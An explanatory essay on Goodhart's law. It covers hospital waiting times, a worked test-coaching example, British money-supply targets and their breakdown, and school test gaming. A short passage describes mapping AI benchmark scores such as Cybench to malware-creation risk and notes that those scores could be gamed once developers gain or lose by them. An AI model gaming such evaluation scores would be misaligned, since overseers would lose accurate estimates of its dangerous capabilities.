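# Indicators that lost predictive power once targeted, from monetary aggregates to credit scores

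## What an indicator predicts and what changes when it becomes a target

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to infer or predict something harder to observe. Central banks have used money supply growth to predict inflation, education authorities have used test scores to infer how much students have learned, and lenders have used credit scores to predict the chance of default. These predictions depend on how people behave when nobody pays or judges them by the number. Once somebody does, people have a reason to behave differently, and the prediction can fail. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England.

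*Notes on Targeting* (2023) uses the example of waiting times in a hospital's emergency department. Waiting time is the indicator, and the outcome is patients' wellbeing, which is likely to suffer more the longer they wait. A health ministry with records from many hospitals could work out a mapping, a rule that turns an average wait into an expected state of the patients. Targeting begins when the ministry attaches rewards, penalties or decisions to the recorded wait. Hospitals can then keep patients in ambulances before the clock starts. The patients wait just as long, but the recorded time falls, and the ministry's rule now predicts healthier patients than the hospital has. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, mention a variant in which hospitals blur the line between admitting a patient and starting treatment.

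A harm mapping is a mapping from an AI system's evaluation scores to the probability or size of a harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a language model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and asked how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create malware successfully. The experts started from 25% for a group without a model and went up to 40–65% for a group with a model that had mastered the benchmark. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the idea to whole chains of events, with an indicator for every quantity in the chain. If developers come to gain or lose by those scores, harm mappings face the same danger as the ministry's rule.

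### The popular version and what it leaves out

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about the auditing of British universities. She was following Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which had put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her own example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects one.

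McIntyre (2000) calls Strathern's wording more succinct and more general than Goodhart's original, but it is also looser. Goodhart said in 1975 that a statistical regularity, meaning a relation between two quantities, will "tend to collapse" under pressure for control purposes. Strathern's sentence mentions only one quantity and omits "tend to".

An invented case in Steele (1999), *What is Goodhart's Law?*, shows why the second quantity matters. A government notices that births rise and fall about a year after wedding ring sales do, so it restricts ring sales to reduce births. The link was real, but couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so the number of births changes little. The count of rings sold is still accurate, but it no longer predicts births.

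The words "tend to" in Goodhart's line also matter. His later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the line as a humorous, throwaway remark based on limited observation. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, and the economist Robert Lucas about economic forecasts, but none of this makes failure certain. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal treatment, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), allows for a benign form. Only evidence about a particular mapping can show whether it fails and how badly.

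### Level, slope and ranking

"Ceases to be a good measure" also runs together three failures that have different consequences.

Suppose every hospital in the country keeps its patients outside for exactly thirty minutes. Recorded waits drop by half an hour, and the ministry's rule gives predictions that are too optimistic by the same amount for every hospital, which is a failure of level. Some hospitals that used to fail a fixed threshold ("no hospital above four hours") now pass it, but comparisons between hospitals are as sound as before.

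Now suppose that hospitals differ in how long they hold ambulances, for reasons unrelated to how well they treat patients. Part of any gap between two recorded waits then reflects ambulance practice, so an hour's difference in recorded wait predicts a smaller difference in wellbeing. Patients at the hospital with the shorter recorded wait can still be expected to do better, but by less than the old rule implies.

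If the most crowded hospitals hold ambulances longest, recorded waits may end up shortest where real waits are longest. A patient who picked the hospital with the shortest recorded wait would then face a long one. In that case, the indicator is misleading even for someone who only wants to rank hospitals.

The type of failure depends on how the manipulation relates to the true value. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data and publishes it. People then falsify their data, at a cost, to obtain a better prediction. When the cost depends on the absolute size of the falsification, everyone adds the same amount, and lowering the rule's intercept restores its accuracy. When the cost depends on the size of the falsification relative to the true value, people add an amount proportional to their true value,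 and the slope must be lowered.

This slope failure is milder than the one in the hospitals. If everyone inflates a figure by half, a true 2 is recorded as a 3, and a statistician who knows this can correct it without losing information. If the inflation varies between hospitals for unrelated reasons, the slope falls because the record contains less information, and re-estimating the slope does not recover it.

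### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration and come from no study. Candidates sit a test. Their skill has mean 0 and variance 1, and their score is skill plus random noise of variance 0.25. When the parts of a score are independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), the best prediction of skill is

predicted skill = (variance of skill ÷ variance of score) × (score − average score).

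Before anyone coaches, the score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.25. The slope for predicting skill from the score is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, so a score of 2 predicts a skill of 1.6.

Then test scores start to determine something candidates care about, and candidates take coaching that raises their scores but not their skill. The coaching adds 1 point on average, with variance 1, and the amount added is unrelated to skill. The average score rises to 1 and the variance of scores rises to 2.25, so the slope drops to 1 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.44. A score of 2 is now 1 above average, so it predicts a skill of 0.44. Anyone still using the old rule overestimates that skill by 1.16.

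Separating the two features of the coaching shows where the fall comes from.

| Coaching | Average score | Slope | Skill predicted by a score of 2 | Chance that the higher scorer of two is the more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 85% |
| Same 1 point for everyone | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 85% |
| Uneven, averaging 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 73% |
| Uneven, averaging 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 73% |

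If everyone had received exactly 1 point, the prediction would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.8. This change in level accounts for 0.80 of the total fall of 1.16. The uneven coaching also changes the slope, which lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.44 and accounts for the other 0.36. The split depends on the order of the steps. If the unevenness comes first, the slope accounts for 0.71 and the level for 0.44. The first order is better because 0.8 is also the old rule's average error over all candidates. The change in slope makes that error larger above the average score and smaller below it, so the old rule is most misleading for the candidates at the top. At a score of 3, its prediction is 1.51 too high.

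In this example, a higher score still predicts higher skill, but less reliably. If we pick two candidates at random, the one with the higher score is now the more skilled 73% of the time, down from 85%.

The ranking does fail under a different kind of cheating, in which nobody is coached but one candidate in a hundred, regardless of skill, obtains the paper in advance and gains 4 points. Candidates who score between 2 and 3 are still mostly honest, with an average skill of about 1.7. Nearly everyone above 4 has seen the paper, and their average skill is about 0.8. A higher score still predicts greater skill over most of the range, but scores at the very top, where a selective employer would look, predict less skill than scores somewhat below them.

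*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a general condition for this. It treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, pursuing the measure does little harm. If large discrepancies are common enough (formally, if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the highest values of the measure, the goal falls as the measure rises. The leaked exam paper is a crude version of this, since it gives a few candidates a discrepancy much larger than the ordinary spread of skill.

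### Changes that need no target

The mapping from an indicator to an outcome can also become inaccurate when nobody is targeting the indicator. One reason is drift, where the relation between the two changes over time. Steele remarks that marriage predicts parenthood less well than it once did, and no government caused that by targeting marriage. Drift can alter the level, the slope or the ranking, so knowing which of these changed is not enough to identify the cause.

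Regression to the mean can be mistaken for cheating. People at the top of any noisy measure tend to owe part of their position to luck, which does not carry over to a second test. Before any coaching, candidates who scored 2 had an average skill of 1.6, so they would average 1.6 on a second test of the same kind. A suspicious examiner might take the drop of 0.4 as a sign that something was wrong with the first result.

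*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this effect as "regressional", one of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this mechanism the easiest of the four to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. When assigning blame, it is better to treat this effect separately. The slope of 0.8 already includes the correction and stays accurate as long as the noise doesn't change, but coaching makes the slope itself wrong.

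### When targeting is to blame

Drift or luck can also make an indicator lose predictive power, so a breakdown that follows a target is weak evidence by itself that the target caused it. The case is much stronger if the timing fits, indicators that nobody targeted kept their predictive power, and people had a known way to change the indicator without changing the outcome.

If targeting causes the mapping's errors, they should begin when the stakes are introduced, or when people learn that stakes are coming, and grow as the stakes rise. This is hard to test because governments often adopt targets in unsettled times. British monetary relationships broke down by 1975, soon after an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation and a property boom and bust, any of which could have disturbed them.

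A general shock should affect targeted and untargeted indicators alike, so comparing them helps show whether targeting did the damage. *Goodhart's law* uses this argument. It reports that several measures of money lost their relation to incomes in the 1970s, and that the damage seemed most extreme in the ones central banks had chosen as targets. But by the same account, each central bank tended to choose the measure that had looked most stable until then. Part of that apparent stability was presumably luck, so some extra deterioration was to be expected even without targeting. Luck can explain why the chosen measure falls back to the level of the others, but it cannot easily explain a fall below that level, which would therefore be better evidence that targeting had an effect.

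Countries did not all target the same measure of money, so comparing them is another way to test whether targeting changes a measure's relation to the economy. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports Andersen's 1985 work on a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted measure had a different relation to the economy from the untargeted ones. This is consistent with people responding to targeting, but it is weaker evidence than a before-and-after record of a targeted measure failing.

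In the hospital case, the ambulances supply the channel, and somebody can go and look at them. Without a channel, a change that comes at the expected time can mislead badly, as a case in Hood and Piotrowska shows. Researchers who suspected European governments of hiding deficits from fiscal rules used a statistic called the stock-flow adjustment, the yearly change in a government's debt minus its deficit for the year. They took large and persistently positive values as a sign of hidden spending. The statistic rose sharply across the European Union around the financial crisis of 2008 because governments were rescuing banks, but a reader with only the numbers might have concluded that governments under pressure had started to cheat. Governments bought bank shares openly, which added to debt but not to the deficit. The rise was larger in Britain than in the Union as a whole because Britain had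 a larger banking sector to rescue. The British figure turned negative when the money started to come back a few years later.

The effect of targeting is harder to detect when an indicator has had consequences attached from the start, because there are no earlier, undistorted figures for comparison. Hood and Piotrowska faced this problem with categories of public spending that the British government created to control spending, where the reported figures were probably distorted from the beginning. The best remaining evidence is whether reported figures move further from the true ones when the incentive gets stronger, such as when the government tightens limits on administration costs.

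## Money-supply targets and the shift to untargeted forms of money

British monetary statistics, unlike those spending categories, go back to before anyone set a target for them, so there is an earlier record for comparison. The outcome here is inflation, the indicator is the amount of money in the economy, and the mapping is a money-demand equation, which economists estimate from past data. A simple version is

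growth in money = inflation + b × growth in real income − c × rise in interest rates.

People need more money when prices rise, because the same shopping costs more. They also need more when their real income (income adjusted for inflation) grows, and b measures how much more. Keeping money in cash or a current account means giving up the interest that other assets pay, so people hold less of it when interest rates rise, and c measures how much less.

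If b and c stay the same, a central bank can rearrange the equation to predict inflation. In a hypothetical case where b is 1, real income grows by 2% a year and interest rates are steady, money growth of 7% goes with inflation of 5%. A central bank that wants inflation of 3% should therefore aim for money growth of 5%. It can use c to work out how much interest rates must rise to slow money growth by a given amount.

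The equation becomes unreliable when people want to hold more or less money for a reason it omits. If they decide to hold an extra 10% at the same income, prices and interest rates, money can grow by an extra 10% without any extra inflation. A central bank that relies on the equation will then forecast too much inflation.

### Goodhart's remark and the equations behind it

Britain's main measure of money, M3, consisted of cash and British residents' deposits at banks in Britain. A narrower measure, M1, counted only cash and deposits that people could withdraw on demand. Both left out deposits with building societies, the mutual lenders that then provided most mortgages.

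Comprehensive statistics on M3 became available only in the 1960s. In *Setting monetary objectives*, Fforde, a senior Bank of England official at the time, recalls that the first results were promising. M3 seemed reliably related to national income and responsive enough to interest rates for the Bank to control it without painful rate increases. In *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, Wood lists the Bank's publication of such findings in 1970 and 1972 among the reasons Britain later adopted targets. Goodhart co-authored the 1970 study.

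By 1975 Goodhart had to explain why the money-demand equations had stopped working. He did so in a paper for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). The paper describes Britain's experience with the monetary system it had adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". His line about regularities that collapse under pressure "for control purposes" comes from this paper. He was referring to the money-demand equation, which the Bank of England had tried to use to steer M3 through interest rates.

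### Competition and Credit Control

In the 1960s the authorities put ceilings on bank lending, and the main banks agreed on what interest to pay on deposits. A bank at its ceiling had little reason to compete for deposits, because it could not lend them out. The amount of money in the economy therefore depended largely on how much the public wanted to hold, which is what a money-demand equation describes.

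The reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both the ceilings and the agreements in late 1971. A bank with a willing borrower could now make the loan first and find the money afterwards by bidding for wholesale deposits, the large sums that companies and financial institutions place at market rates of interest. Hotson, who worked at the Bank of England as a young economist, describes banks deciding how much to lend and then adjusting their wholesale deposits to match in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010). Nelson notes in *Karl Brunner and U.K. Monetary Debate* (2019) that M3 included wholesale deposits, unlike M2, the broad measure in the United States.

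This changed how M3 responded to interest rates. Under the old equation, a rise in rates made deposits less attractive than other assets, so people held fewer of them. But wholesale deposits paid market rates, so their holders had little reason to move their money when rates rose. Borrowers were also slow to react. Wood notes that bank lending could increase for the first few months after a rise, because customers borrowed to pay the higher interest.

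The Bank raised rates sharply in June 1972 and again in the summer of 1973, but M3 kept growing. According to *The long road to 1981*, a history based on official papers, M3 grew by more than 60% in the two years after October 1971, or about 26% a year. Bank lending drove the growth in the first nine months. After that the main cause was the government's deficit, because only a third of its new debt was sold outside the banks. The Competition and Credit Control reform therefore explains only part of the surge, but Fforde says the equations based on 1960s data were "useless" once it had taken effect.

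The failure was partial. Inflation passed 25% in 1975, as monetarists (economists who see money growth as the main cause of inflation) had warned it would. Someone who had ignored the equations and worried about the growth of M3 would have been right. Fforde objects that energy prices had also soared and that many wages rose automatically with prices. Because of the oil shock, the episode cannot show how much of the inflation came from money growth.

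Officials' reliance on the equations helped cause the equations to fail. Fforde explains that officials found it easier to give up direct controls on lending because the equations suggested that interest rates could replace them. Giving up the controls removed the conditions in which the equations had held, a problem that Lucas's critique of economic forecasting describes in general terms. This differs from the case of the hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances, because no bank was trying to manipulate M3 in these years.

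### The corset

By late 1973 the government wanted to slow M3 growth without raising interest rates further, so it turned to the Supplementary Special Deposits scheme, soon known as the corset. *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability* (Batini and Nelson, 2005) emphasises this motive. The Bank of England set a permitted growth rate for each bank's interest-bearing deposits. A bank that exceeded it had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England without interest, and the required share rose with the size of the excess. Beyond a certain point, an extra deposit cost a bank more than it could earn by lending the money.

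Suppose a company wanted to borrow £1 million from a bank that had reached its limit under the corset, while a pension fund had £1 million to deposit. Normally the bank would take the deposit and make the loan, and the deposit would count towards M3. Instead, the company could issue a bill, a promise to pay a fixed sum in a few months. The bank would guarantee the bill for a fee, and the pension fund would buy it. The company would still get its loan and the fund would have a safe, short-term asset, but M3 did not include bills.

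Economists call this disintermediation, because the lending no longer passes through the bank's books. As in the ambulance trick, the credit still exists, but officials don't count it. Fforde writes that, by the end of the 1970s, people were losing confidence that the corset restrained credit rather than merely producing "cosmetic" manipulation of the target. The Bank later published a wider measure of private-sector liquidity that included bank bills.

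The government imposed and lifted the corset repeatedly during the decade, reimposing it for the last time in 1978. In October 1979 it abolished exchange controls, which had limited how residents could move money abroad. Banks could then arrange sterling deposits and loans through overseas offices, where the corset did not apply. Hotson, who had worked to master the scheme, says it was "blown away almost overnight".

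The government ended the corset in the summer of 1980. Banks no longer had a reason to keep business off their books, so lending that had taken the form of bills returned as ordinary loans and deposits. M3 rose quickly for several months, but part of the rise was existing credit moving back onto banks' books, so M3 had been understated before the change and its growth was overstated during it.

Goodhart had seen the risk of such a result. In 1979 some of the new government's advisers wanted the Bank to control the monetary base, which is cash plus the reserves that banks hold at the central bank. Goodhart argued that trying to do so would lead to either cosmetic control of the target or violent swings in interest rates.

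### The £M3 targets

When the corset began as a restraint on banks, the authorities did not publish their aims for M3. Public targets began in July 1976, during a run on the pound, when the Chancellor, Denis Healey, said that M3 should grow by about 12% over the financial year. He later wrote that he did this largely to placate the financial markets. In December he gave a range of 9–13% for sterling M3, or £M3, which excludes deposits in foreign currencies.

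By this time few people at the Bank had much faith in an equation for M3. An internal note of 1977, which Hotson quotes, reported that there was "no obvious simple, single equation" for it. Officials preferred £M3 for another reason, which was that it fitted into the government's accounts:

rise in £M3 ≈ government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + bank lending to the private sector + money from abroad.

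A target for £M3 therefore put pressure on ministers to borrow less. Batini and Nelson criticise the use of this formula, arguing that it is true by definition but does not show how banks or their customers will behave. If banks buy more government debt while their reserves stay the same, they have to lend less to everyone else, so £M3 need not rise. Savage (1979), in *Monetary Targets and the Control of the Money Supply*, also found that government borrowing accounted for less than half of the variation in money growth between 1963 and 1978.

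Goodhart was one of the few senior officials at the Bank who supported targets. According to Hotson, he did so because politicians nearly always wanted to delay raising interest rates, and a public target would make delay harder. Someone can expect a target to distort an indicator and still support the target if they think policy would be worse without it.

Margaret Thatcher's government gave £M3 a much larger role. Its Medium-Term Financial Strategy, published in March 1980, set a target range of 7–11% for £M3 growth in the first year and lowered the range by one point a year, to 4–8% in 1983–84. The strategy was based on the belief that slower money growth would bring inflation down.

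Between June 1979 and April 1980, £M3 grew by 9.6%, within the government's previous target, which was also 7–11%. But the corset was in force throughout, and inflation reached 22% in the year to May 1980. Between February 1980 and April 1981, £M3 grew by 19.1%, far above the new range, yet inflation fell to 13% by January 1981 and was about 5% in 1983. If real income and interest rates had been steady, the simple equation would have predicted inflation of about 19% from money growth of 19%, so £M3 gave the wrong forecast even allowing for a two-year delay.

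The end of the corset was only one cause of the overshoot. *The long road to 1981* reports an analysis by the economist David Cobham in which government borrowing accounted for the largest part. Bank lending contributed less, and its contribution reflected pressure on companies in the recession as well as the returning loans. Fforde adds that households were saving more and banks were passing these savings on to businesses. Companies had also turned to bank loans because years of high and unpredictable inflation had made long-term bonds unattractive. None of this implied that people were about to spend more.

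The government soon began to discount £M3, its own indicator. Gordon Richardson, the Bank's governor, compared it to a garden thermometer that shows a high temperature when there is frost on the trees, leading a sensible gardener to conclude that it is broken. Industrial production was falling fast and the pound was very strong, so the authorities cut interest rates from 17% to 16% in July 1980, 14% in November and 12% the following March, although £M3 was still above its range. Hotson concludes that strict targeting lasted less than a year.

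Looser targets continued, and the authorities found ways to make £M3 look better, mainly through overfunding, which meant selling more government debt than was needed to cover the government's borrowing. When a pension fund bought the extra debt, it paid from its bank deposit, so £M3 fell. The authorities used the proceeds to buy commercial bills from the banks, which allowed the banks to keep lending. Critics alleged that some companies took advantage of this by borrowing cheaply through bills and depositing the money at a higher rate, which would have added to £M3 without any spending.

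In 1984 Nigel Lawson, who had become Chancellor the year before, dropped the targets for M1 and for a wide measure of liquidity, both of which were overshooting, and added one for the monetary base. He ended overfunding in 1985. £M3 then rose above its range again, and he suspended the target that October. £M3 also overshot its final range, 11–15% for 1986–87, because banks were taking mortgage business from building societies, whose deposits £M3 had never included. The March 1987 Budget set no target for broad money, and in 1992 Britain began to target inflation itself.

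### North America and Germany

In the United States, the money-demand equations failed in the opposite direction. From about 1974, Americans held less M1 than the equations implied, a shortfall economists called "missing money". Banks could not legally pay interest on ordinary chequing accounts, so as interest rates rose, companies lost more by leaving money in them. Computers also made it cheaper to move idle balances into interest-paying assets that did not count as M1. The shortfall began before the Federal Reserve announced its first public targets in 1975, so those targets cannot have started it.

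M1 became unreliable again in the early 1980s, when new chequing accounts that paid interest attracted savings as well as spending money. The Federal Reserve gave it less weight from 1982 and relied more on M2, which also included savings deposits. M2 stayed reliable for longer. Nelson reports that its velocity, the ratio of national income to M2, showed no lasting trend from the mid-1950s to about 1992. In the early 1990s households moved savings from banks into funds that held shares and bonds, and in 1993 the Federal Reserve downgraded M2 too. By then the Federal Reserve had been announcing ranges for M2 for almost two decades, so targeting did not quickly destroy the relation between M2 and national income, although policy was rarely based on M2 alone.

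Canada is a better example of what people usually mean by Goodhart's law. The Bank of Canada adopted a target for M1, a narrow measure of money, in 1975, and Canadian officials told other central bankers that their equation for narrow money was reasonably stable. M1 growth slowed broadly as planned, but inflation was higher in 1981 than in 1975. High interest rates and new kinds of account had given Canadians reasons to keep money outside M1. The bank dropped the target in 1982. Its governor, Gerald Bouey, remarked that the bank had not abandoned the monetary aggregates (the official measures of money), but that they had abandoned it.

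In Britain, £M3 missed its target while inflation fell, whereas in Canada, M1 met its target while inflation stayed high. A central bank is more likely to notice the British kind of failure, because a missed target makes people ask what has gone wrong. When the indicator meets its target, the problem appears only in inflation itself, perhaps years later.

Germany is the main counterexample. Its central bank, the Bundesbank, announced monetary targets from late 1974 until the euro replaced the mark in 1999. Money demand stayed fairly stable for most of that time, even after reunification in 1990 added East Germany's economy. Germany had freed interest rates on deposits in 1967, before it had any targets, so unlike Britain in 1971, it did not go through such a change while relying on equations from the earlier system. Lower inflation also gave people less reason to look for substitutes for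 money.

The Bundesbank also treated its targets less strictly than their prominence suggested. It missed roughly half of them and often explained the miss instead of forcing money growth back into the target range. That may have helped protect the indicator, since nobody had to distort the figures to satisfy the bank. The German record shows that a monetary target can coexist with stable money demand for decades, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a central bank insists on meeting its target.

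### Better-weighted measures

Some economists blame the way central banks added up money. M3 treated a pound in a wholesale deposit as equal to a pound in cash, although the depositor might hold it mainly for the interest. In 1980 the American economist William Barnett proposed weighting each kind of money by the interest its holders give up. He reasoned that people accept a lower return only if the asset is useful for making payments. The result is a Divisia index, after the French economist François Divisia.

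An invented economy has £50 billion in cash, which pays no interest, and £50 billion in wholesale deposits, which pay 9%. An asset that can't be used for payments pays 10%. People give up £5 billion a year in interest by holding the cash and £0.5 billion by holding the deposits, so cash gets a weight of about 91% in the Divisia index and deposits about 9%. If the deposits then grow by 20%, the simple total grows by 10%, but the Divisia index grows by only about 1.8%.

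An index of this kind would have reacted much less to the boom in wholesale deposits after 1971 and to their return in 1980. Barnett and his supporters argue that money-demand equations based on it kept working in periods when equations based on simple totals failed. But the weighting would also have muted the growth in wholesale deposits in 1972 and 1973, which came before the worst inflation of the decade. The index also would not have captured credit that had moved into bills, unless it included bills.

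The records of M3 and Divisia indices are also hard to compare because central banks have published Divisia indices, but none has run its policy by a strict target for one. If targeting damages an indicator, an untargeted index should look better than M3 even if its weights are no improvement. If a Divisia index were targeted, commercial banks could also change it by changing the interest they pay on deposits, since the weights depend on that interest.

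According to Nelson, the economist Karl Brunner had a simpler objection to M3, that wholesale deposits perhaps did not belong in a measure of money. In 1982 the Bank of England introduced a version of M2 that it described as "transactions money". Narrower measures also had problems. Fforde writes that many of his colleagues had at some point converted to M1, only to find that "the new faith soon loses its apparent attractions".

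### What targeting can be blamed for

Targeting did not cause the first British failure. The equations for M3 broke down between 1971 and 1973, when there was no public target and the Treasury did not want one. One official wrote that if a target meant something to aim at and hit, Britain could not have one for the money supply. The Bank was trying to influence M3, so there was some pressure "for control purposes" in Goodhart's sense, but the equations failed because a reform changed what banks could do.

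Britain did not target M1 until 1982, so it provides a comparison. Research at the Bank in 1978 had found its relation to the economy reasonably stable. Then banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and by 1982 a colleague of Hotson's had re-estimated the equations and judged them "useless for policy". Competition between banks could therefore destroy an indicator's predictive power even when nobody was targeting it.

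Savage found a correlation of just 0.02 between the growth of M1 and of £M3 from 1972 to 1978, so the two moved almost independently. This weakens Goodhart's later observation that the measures central banks chose as targets seemed to suffer most, because one measure could fail while another held up for reasons unrelated to targeting. Hotson says the Bank's most robust equation predicted the demand for banknotes from consumer spending. Statisticians used it to plan work at the printing plant, and no policy depended on it. But banknotes were also the form of money that changed least, so the equation's good record does not show that freedom from targeting kept it reliable.

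The corset and overfunding provide the strongest evidence against targeting. Both could reduce £M3 through a known mechanism without a matching fall in credit, and the distortion changed when the policy did. £M3 jumped after the corset ended in 1980, and it rose above its range after overfunding ended in 1985. Banks caused the first distortion by avoiding a penalty, and the authorities, who had staked their reputation on the £M3 figure, caused the second.

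Both practices held £M3 down while they lasted, however, and the main error in the 1980s was that £M3 growth pointed to more inflation than followed. Targeting can explain only the part of this growth that came from reversing the earlier distortions, chiefly in the months after the corset ended. Without overfunding, £M3 would have exceeded its targets by more in the early 1980s, and forecasts of inflation based on it would have been even less accurate.

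## School tests and effort moved towards what is measured

Test scores are easier to check than monetary aggregates, because pupils can take a second test in the same subject with no consequences attached. A central bank that doubted its money figures could only wait to see what happened to inflation, which depends on much besides money. The second test can serve as an audit measure, meaning a low-stakes check on an indicator that people have reason to distort. In the United States, the usual audit measure for state school tests is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that has tested samples of pupils since 1969.

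### Campbell's two laws

Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, made two claims in the sentence now known as Campbell's law. The first is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number itself. The second is that the indicator will also become more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", that is, the work behind the number.

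Campbell's police example shows both effects. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could make the rate misleadingly high by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime. Plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment, had a worse effect. A burglar caught in the act could get a shorter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, since each confession raised the clearance rate. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose 1966 study Campbell used, believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

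Campbell's school example comes from an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. The contractors defended this by saying they had met the agreed goal of improving scores on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value and distorted teaching once the scores became the goal.

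Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". His cases show that corruption happens and how it works, but he picked them because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common it is or how large the errors are. The closest he came to a comparison was between Chicago's vote count and its census figures. Officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little.

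He also suggested remedies. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and a teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle, so he wanted institutions to make such scrutiny permanent. He also wanted researchers to study indicators that seemed resistant to corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The index is the better model because it was already used regularly in political decisions, whereas the census may have escaped corruption because so little depended on it.

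Campbell's last suggestion was to use several imperfect indicators together, though he noted that Ridgeway, who had written about performance measures in 1956, doubted this would help. One of Campbell's examples suggests why replacing one indicator with another is not enough. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set them by number.

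### A test as a sample

A mathematics course covers far more than a test can, so examiners ask about a small part of it and infer how well pupils know the rest, much as a pollster infers a country's views from a thousand people. The inference works as long as pupils know the tested part about as well as the untested part.

*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a chapter in a standard handbook of educational measurement, follows the work of the education researcher Daniel Koretz. It explains how a test that starts as a fair sample can become predictable. Test makers tend to reuse kinds of question that work well, and they need some continuity to compare one year with the next, so teachers notice what comes up. Ho and Polikoff cite a 2011 analysis of 138 pairs of state standards and state tests, which found that some of the required content went untested year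 after year.

An invented example shows what teachers can do with this knowledge. A course has ten topics and 100 hours of lessons, and pupils have mastered 50% of each topic. The test covers the same four topics every year. Mastery of a topic rises by 2 percentage points for each hour added and falls by 2 for each hour removed.

| Use of lesson time | Tested topics (the score) | Untested topics | Whole course |
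|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours on every topic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 18 hours moved from untested to tested topics | 59% | 44% | 50% |
| The same, plus 10 extra hours on tested topics | 64% | 44% | 52% |
| 10 extra hours spread over all topics | 52% | 52% | 52% |

In the second row, the score rises by 9 points, but pupils know no more mathematics than before. The classes in the last two rows learned the same amount, but their scores differ by 12 points. In practice, an extra hour probably helps less when a topic already has plenty of time. If so, moving hours between topics would reduce what pupils learn overall.

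### Where the effort goes

Koretz calls this shift towards tested topics "reallocation". It also happens between subjects, and several studies have found that schools took time from subjects the state did not test. If a school replaces a history lesson with a mathematics lesson, its pupils learn more mathematics and their scores correctly show it, but they also learn less history, and no state test measures that loss.

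Teachers can also spend time on the form of the questions, which Koretz calls coaching. They might teach pupils to eliminate the obviously wrong answers in a multiple-choice question and guess among the rest. A little practice may make scores more accurate if pupils would otherwise misread the questions. Further practice raises the score while knowledge of the subject stays the same, or falls slightly because the practice takes time the class could have spent learning.

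The way a state combines pupils' scores also affects whose progress helps a school. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, states judged schools mainly by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark called "proficient", and the target was to rise to 100% by 2014. A pupil who moved from just below the mark to just above it helped the school, while a much weaker pupil who made more progress but stayed below the mark did not. A school might need only a few more pupils to pass. Ho and Polikoff describe a school with 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, facing a target of 75%. Under an alternative rule that rewarded a 10% cut in the number of failing pupils, it needed only five more passes, and California's allowance for chance variation reduced that to two.

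Pupils near the pass mark may learn more from the extra attention, and the others may learn less. Average learning could rise or fall, but the pass rate will exaggerate any improvement even if every individual score is accurate. The evidence that teachers shifted their attention in this way is mixed. One study found gains concentrated among pupils close to the mark, but others looked for the same pattern in test results and did not find it.

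When a teacher cheats by correcting a pupil's answers, the score rises without any learning. The pupil may even learn less later, because a good score hides the need for help. In Atlanta, a cheating scandal led to racketeering convictions for 11 educators. A Chicago study used a statistical search for odd patterns of scores to estimate that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated.

### State gains and NAEP gains

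If pupils have become better at mathematics, they should also do better on other mathematics tests, so researchers have compared gains on state tests with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Comparing pass rates in a single year would not work, because one test may have an easier pass mark. That could explain the whole difference in Alabama in 2003, when 77% of fourth graders (aged nine or ten) were classed as proficient readers on the state test and 22% on NAEP.

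The studies measure gains in standard deviations, dividing the change in the average score by the spread of scores among pupils. For comparison, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) cites a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations in reading between third graders in large and small classes in Tennessee.

The largest discrepancy comes from Kentucky, which introduced a new test in the early 1990s. *Gauging Growth*, by Fuller, Wright and colleagues, reports that fourth-grade reading scores on the test rose by three quarters of a standard deviation in the first two years, while Kentucky's NAEP scores for the same grade did not change. Koretz and Barron examined the gains in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998).

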